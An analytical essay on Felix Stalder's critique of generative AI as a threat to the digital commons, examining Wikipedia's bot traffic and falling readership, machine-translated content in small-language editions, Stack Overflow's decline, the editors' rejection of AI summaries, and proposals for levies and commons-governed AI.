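In *Political ideas of the network society*, the political theorist August questions the belief that a networked society needs network-like government. He traces this belief to cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves through information and feedback. In his view, computer networks don't determine the form politics takes, and ideas of self-organisation compete with others, such as political sovereignty. One of his examples is the internet engineer David Clark, who in 1992 rejected "kings, presidents and voting" in favour of "rough consensus and running code". August considers this an attack on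 representative democracy. Stalder quotes the same statement in *Digitale Solidarität* as an excellent summary of the principles of hacker culture.

On his website, Stalder responds to an article by August on the cybernetic roots of some of the book's theoretical tools. He fully agrees that the cybernetic framework is limiting today and says this is why he combined it with other perspectives. If so, he can't defend government by consensus by arguing that it suits networks. He would have to show that it gives people more control than a vote would, and a vote may well be the better method for 10,000 bike-share riders who will never all meet.

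## What does generative AI change in the argument?

When Stalder wrote most of *The Digital Condition* in 2015, he had in mind the algorithms of Google's search engine and social media recommendation systems, which sort material people have already made. Generative AI produces new text, images, sound or code from patterns in its training material, much of which came from Wikipedia, open-source software and other digital commons.

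In an interview held on 20 January 2025 and published in August 2026 in *Generative Systems and the Politics of Knowledge* (Sudmann, 2026), Stalder says he still finds his three cultural forms useful for analysing AI. He gave them roughly equal weight in 2015, but he now thinks the algorithmic one dominates. Models recombine existing culture statistically, and much of the negotiation over what counts as good or important has moved from scattered communities into algorithmic systems. As evidence, he points to the rankings of the world's largest companies and richest people. These rankings show who earns money from algorithms, but not whether algorithms now shape people's views of the world more than friends, teachers or colleagues do.

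In the same interview, Stalder doubts that AI ethics can restrain the industry. His lawyer friends joke that ethics is for people who don't want to be punished when they are caught cheating. He argues that the main AI companies move wealth and decision-making power to very few people, and that sprinkling "ethical dust" on them won't stop this. He gives the example of robots.txt, a file in which website owners list the pages they want crawlers (programs that copy web pages automatically) to avoid. Search engines generally seemed to comply, but AI crawlers often fetch the same material thousands of times against the site's instructions. In this case, a voluntary convention failed once ignoring it became profitable, but we can infer little from it about how companies would treat a law with fines.

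Around this time, while the EU was drafting its first code of practice for general-purpose AI, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked Stalder for an opening statement at a workshop. In his abstract, *It's commoning, not commons!*, he calls generative AI "the opposite of the commons". He writes that AI companies treat the commons as free beer and care about nothing else in it. But a commons also needs people who engage with one another and make their own rules. Generative AI isolates its users and serves them under opaque rules that others set centrally.

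This criticism is harsher than his criticism of platforms. Facebook's users had no binding say over its rules, but they could argue with one another there and even organise protests against the company. A person who questions a chatbot can't see what other people asked or what it told them. If people take more of their questions to chatbots, public deliberation may shrink too, and "post-democracy" would then be too mild a term.

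The workshop led to a paper in August 2025, which Stalder signed with 23 others. Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons*, leave five questions open:

- How can the commons attract enough contributions if people turn to chatbots for information?
- How can websites defend themselves against crawlers without closing the open web?
- How should technical standards, licences and laws reflect what the organisations that host commons consent to?
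- What will machine-made content do to open databases and archives?
- Who should bear the financial and environmental costs of supplying AI developers with data?

The signatories also expect benefits, such as better catalogue data for large collections and translations that reach more readers. But in his own workshop abstract, Stalder can't see generative AI serving the commons "beyond narrow technical fields".

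In *The Decline of the Digital Commons*, Stalder (2026) writes that from the late 1990s, supporters of the digital commons wanted quite different things from it, including a renewed market capitalism, self-governing institutions and an economy beyond capitalism. This ambiguity allowed digital capitalism to partly absorb the commons in the 2010s. People kept up everyday commoning, but he thinks the commercial rollout of AI now threatens many of those practices too.

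On 26 June 2026 Stalder gave a keynote in Vienna, "Beyond Openness", in a session on *Sustaining Digital Commons*. Its abstract calls AI an "existential threat" to the digital commons and gives three reasons. AI companies extract resources without giving anything back. AI floods the commons with low-quality content, which makes more work for moderators. It also undermines open, collaborative knowledge-making. Stalder asks, "Open for whom?", and wants to defend the commons more robustly as a social space.

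### What the companies take and what comes back

Stalder calls the situation almost a tragedy of the commons "all over again". This is in tension with a 2020 article in which he and Dulong de Rosnay argued that use does not deplete a digital commons. An encyclopedia article remains intact no matter how often a crawler copies it, but the servers that deliver it have limited capacity.

The Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot traffic at Wikimedia* explains why crawlers cost more to serve than readers. Many people read the same popular pages, so the Foundation keeps copies of these in caches. Crawlers also visit obscure pages, which more often have to come from the main data centre. Bots therefore account for about 35 per cent of page views but 65 per cent of the most expensive traffic. Noroozian and colleagues add that bandwidth used to download images and other media grew by 50 per cent between January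 2024 and April 2025.

These figures describe early 2025, and the trend since then is mixed. *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (Tarkowski and Valdelli, 2026) reports that views by bots that identify themselves fell from a peak of 5.9 billion in October 2023 to 3.5 billion in March 2026. The share of traffic from bots that don't identify themselves grew from about 4 per cent in 2021 to a peak of 20.4 per cent in September 2025.

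In return for its content, Wikipedia used to get readers from Google, some of whom became editors or gave money. Tarkowski and Valdelli put the fall in human page views at 8 per cent in 2025 and at an average of 11.7 per cent in the first five months of 2026. In May 2026 people viewed 12.4 billion pages, the lowest monthly figure since the Foundation began collecting these data in 2015. The Foundation worries that fewer visits will mean fewer volunteers and donors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*.

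AI probably caused only part of the fall in Wikipedia's traffic. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports a University of Washington finding that Google's AI summaries reduced search referrals to Wikipedia by about 5 per cent, though Google disputes the metric. Search brought 36 per cent of Wikipedia's human traffic in 2025, so a 5 per cent loss of referrals is roughly 2 per cent of the total. Chatbots may account for some of the rest, but the Wikimedia Foundation also blames social media, and many younger people prefer video.

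Companies also give something back. Google gave the Foundation more than $10 million before it became a paying customer, and several AI companies now pay for access. But the gifts were voluntary, so Stalder's criticism is fairest as a complaint that the companies decide what, if anything, to give back.

### Poor text and the people who clean it up

The clearest damage from low-quality content is in small languages. According to Tarkowski and Valdelli, editors of four African-language Wikipedias estimated that 40 to 60 per cent of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. In September 2025 the administrators of the Greenlandic Wikipedia closed it, saying that AI-generated content was harming the language. A small edition may be one of the few sources of structured text in its language, so AI developers train on it, and its errors can reappear in later machine translations.

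Machine translation is older than chatbots, so generative AI did not cause every bad article. The editors' estimates also don't measure how many hours people spend on repairs. Volunteers on the large editions have at least been able to defend them. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) describes how English Wikipedia allows AI text only under narrow conditions, runs an organised clean-up project and lets administrators quickly delete AI-written pages that nobody has reviewed. German Wikipedia has considered banning such text outright. An edition with a handful of active editors can adopt the same rules but may have nobody to enforce them.

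AI tools also help people who would otherwise find complex editing too hard. But *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* cites research that says editors have to check and adapt what the tools produce. An article that someone can generate in a minute may take another person an evening to check for references that don't exist.

### Are people still making knowledge together?

The strongest evidence for Stalder's third harm comes from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. When a programmer posts a question there, others can correct the answers, and strangers with the same problem can read the exchange years later. If she asks a chatbot instead, she may get an answer faster, but nobody else sees it.

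Noroozian and colleagues cite a study that one of them, del Rio-Chanona, wrote with Laurentsyeva and Wachs. It compared Stack Overflow with Russian and Chinese counterparts, whose users had no official access to ChatGPT. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25 per cent relative to those sites. The comparison helps rule out a general loss of interest in such forums, which should have affected all of them.

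The later collapse was much larger. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) reports that new questions on Stack Overflow fell from 108,563 in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to 25,566 in December 2024. Tarkowski and Valdelli present the site as a warning of what awaits Wikipedia. But by their own figure, it received more than 200,000 questions a month at its peak, so it had lost almost half of them before ChatGPT existed. AI seems to have sped up a decline that had other causes too.

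*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) finds that easy questions declined while difficult ones became more common. Experts may be glad to answer fewer repetitive questions, but beginners ask most of the easy ones, and *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites research showing that the decline was concentrated among newer users. A community that loses its beginners can look healthy for years, until its experienced members retire and nobody has learned to replace them.

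Other communities have held up better. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) estimates that, after the launch, posts in groups where people ask factual questions rose by 5.1 per cent relative to other groups. The rise may be due to chance, but the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4 per cent in the period studied. Studies of Wikipedia have found only small effects on editing, and for now the site is losing readers faster than it is losing editors. Stalder's "existential threat" therefore describes what has happened to Stack Overflow but is still a forecast for Wikipedia.

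Vincent is more hopeful in *How we can understand, and react to, the complicated impacts of AI*. He points out that AI coding tools bring in people who might never have contributed to Wikipedia, and that the tools fix some bugs. He thinks AI could support knowledge commons, but calls the present situation very precarious.

### When Wikipedia's editors rejected AI summaries

In June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation announced on an English Wikipedia discussion page that it would run a two-week trial of AI-written article summaries. Some mobile readers would be able to open a short summary above an article, written in simpler language and labeled as unverified. Staff invited editors to fill in a survey.

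Editors replied on the discussion page instead, and most were strongly opposed. They feared that errors would damage Wikipedia's reputation for reliability, and they disliked putting text that no editor had worked on above collaboratively written articles. The Foundation paused the trial that month. Its staff admitted they should have introduced the idea better and said they had no plans to bring in summaries without involving editors.

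Staff both designed the trial and decided to stop it. Editors had no formal vote on the software, so in principle their position resembled that of the Facebook users whose objections the company overrode in 2012. The outcome differed because the Foundation depends on the unpaid work of the editors who complained, which gave them something close to a veto.

Readers took almost no part. The summaries were meant for people who find Wikipedia's articles too difficult, and they rarely follow technical discussion pages. Some of them might have welcomed the trial. Stalder's principle that participants should make the rules favours the editors, because they do the work, but it does little for people who depend on a commons without contributing to it.

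The editors' veto also applies only to their own site. They can't stop Google from drawing on their work to put an AI summary of the same subject above its search results.

### Should a commons shut AI developers out?

In his workshop abstract, Stalder asks how to "fork" the digital commons from generative AI. Programmers fork a project when they split it into two versions that develop separately. He wants to make the two models incompatible, and thinks this will take legal, technical and social innovation.

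Technical barriers to crawling are crude. A robots.txt file works only if crawlers identify themselves and obey it, and Noroozian and colleagues warn that blocking can also shut out researchers and web archives. They want standards that at least distinguish AI crawlers from those of search engines and archives. If websites close themselves to crawlers, AI developers with enough money can buy data elsewhere, which smaller ones can't afford to do.

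The law offers Wikipedia's editors little help with work they have already published. The site's licence lets anyone reuse the text, even commercially, if they credit it and share adaptations on the same terms. Khattar and Kostakis (2026), in *Mining the commons*, call mass scraping legal but unethical. Editors could in theory adopt a stricter licence for future work, but they couldn't withdraw the permission they have already given or remove their work from copies of a trained model already in circulation.

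Stalder's question "Open for whom?" leaves room for a commons that stays open to readers, researchers and small projects but sets conditions for companies that copy it in bulk. Noroozian and colleagues likewise invoke Ostrom's principle of clear boundaries. Stalder's position has changed since 2020, when he and Dulong de Rosnay thought digital commons could draw their boundaries loosely. Under pressure from AI, Wikipedia starts to look more like a commons that needs clear boundaries, such as a fishery or the data commons he proposed for information about people's lives.

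Some people in the commons do not want to fork. Wikimedia Deutschland's *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026) describes the organization's Embedding Project, which since 2024 has aimed to make Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database, useful for building more ethical AI models. The project makes the commons more compatible with AI in the hope that the community can then shape the technology.

### Should AI companies pay?

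Wikimedia Enterprise already sells fast, reliable access to the data, and its customers include Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, objects to calling these agreements "licensing deals". Individual editors hold the copyright, so the Foundation has no permission to sell. Companies pay for a better service but can still copy the same text for free, which limits how much the Foundation can charge.

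Khattar and Kostakis argue for a "commons levy" on high-volume commercial use. They would spend the income on, for example, under-resourced languages and support for contributors, and would cap any one client's share of the budget. Without a cap, a company could gain influence by threatening to stop paying. They accept that Wikipedia needs the money, but think payment turns into enclosure when the terms are opaque and the community has no meaningful oversight of them.

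A levy would work well for covering server costs. It would do less for editors who spend evenings checking invented references, and paying them could change why people edit. It also wouldn't bring readers back. To bring them back, Tarkowski and Valdelli want AI companies to credit their sources, and Wikimedia to help build and govern its own AI interfaces by 2030.

### Could AI itself be a commons?

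*The Commons Approach* (Mayer, Knaus and Skupien, 2025) argues that AI which takes from the commons must also be built for the commons. It calls for participatory governance and shared infrastructure with long-term funding. Sebastian Koth makes a similar case in the Weizenbaum Institute's *KI-Innovation beruht auf Commons, nicht Big Tech* ("AI innovation rests on commons, not Big Tech"). He imagines public AI as many decentralised systems rather than one run by a single state agency. Hospitals, universities or industries would adapt these systems to their own needs, and the systems would be accessible, accountable and lasting.

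His example is BLOOM, a language model that more than 1,000 researchers from over 70 countries developed and released in 2022. It matched OpenAI's GPT-3 at the time, and Koth values the cooperation as much as the result. BLOOM shows that a large group can build such a model once, but Koth underrates how much harder it is to keep up with companies that release better ones every few months. General-purpose models also now do a great deal of specialised work, contrary to his claim that they can manage only general tasks, so a local system has to compete with them even in its own speciality.

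Many companies call a model open when they publish its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model, keep their data private and change how it behaves. These are real advantages over a chatbot that runs only on a company's servers.

Publishing a model's weights doesn't give users a say, however. Suppose a group of Wikipedia editors finds that an open-weight model describes a disputed border in one country's terms. They can retrain their own copy, but they can't make the company correct the next version, reveal which training texts led to the description, or keep publishing weights. The company's own service will also go on giving everyone else the old answer. Mayer and colleagues list what is usually missing from "open" AI, including the training code, information about the data and any stable form of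 governance. Even if a company published all of its code and data, it could still make every decision alone. Published weights are therefore a resource but not yet a commons in Stalder's sense.

Stalder is much more open to analytical AI, which recognises or classifies existing material rather than producing new content. He can imagine "many ways" of using it to serve the commons. Wikipedia's volunteers, for instance, have long used software that learns to spot likely vandalism, and an editor can undo its mistakes. Transkribus, one of the smaller alternatives Tarkowski and Valdelli mention, has built hundreds of open models for working with historical documents and governs them as a cooperative. An archivist can check the machine's reading of a letter against the original, and an archive that belongs to the cooperative has a say in how the service develops.
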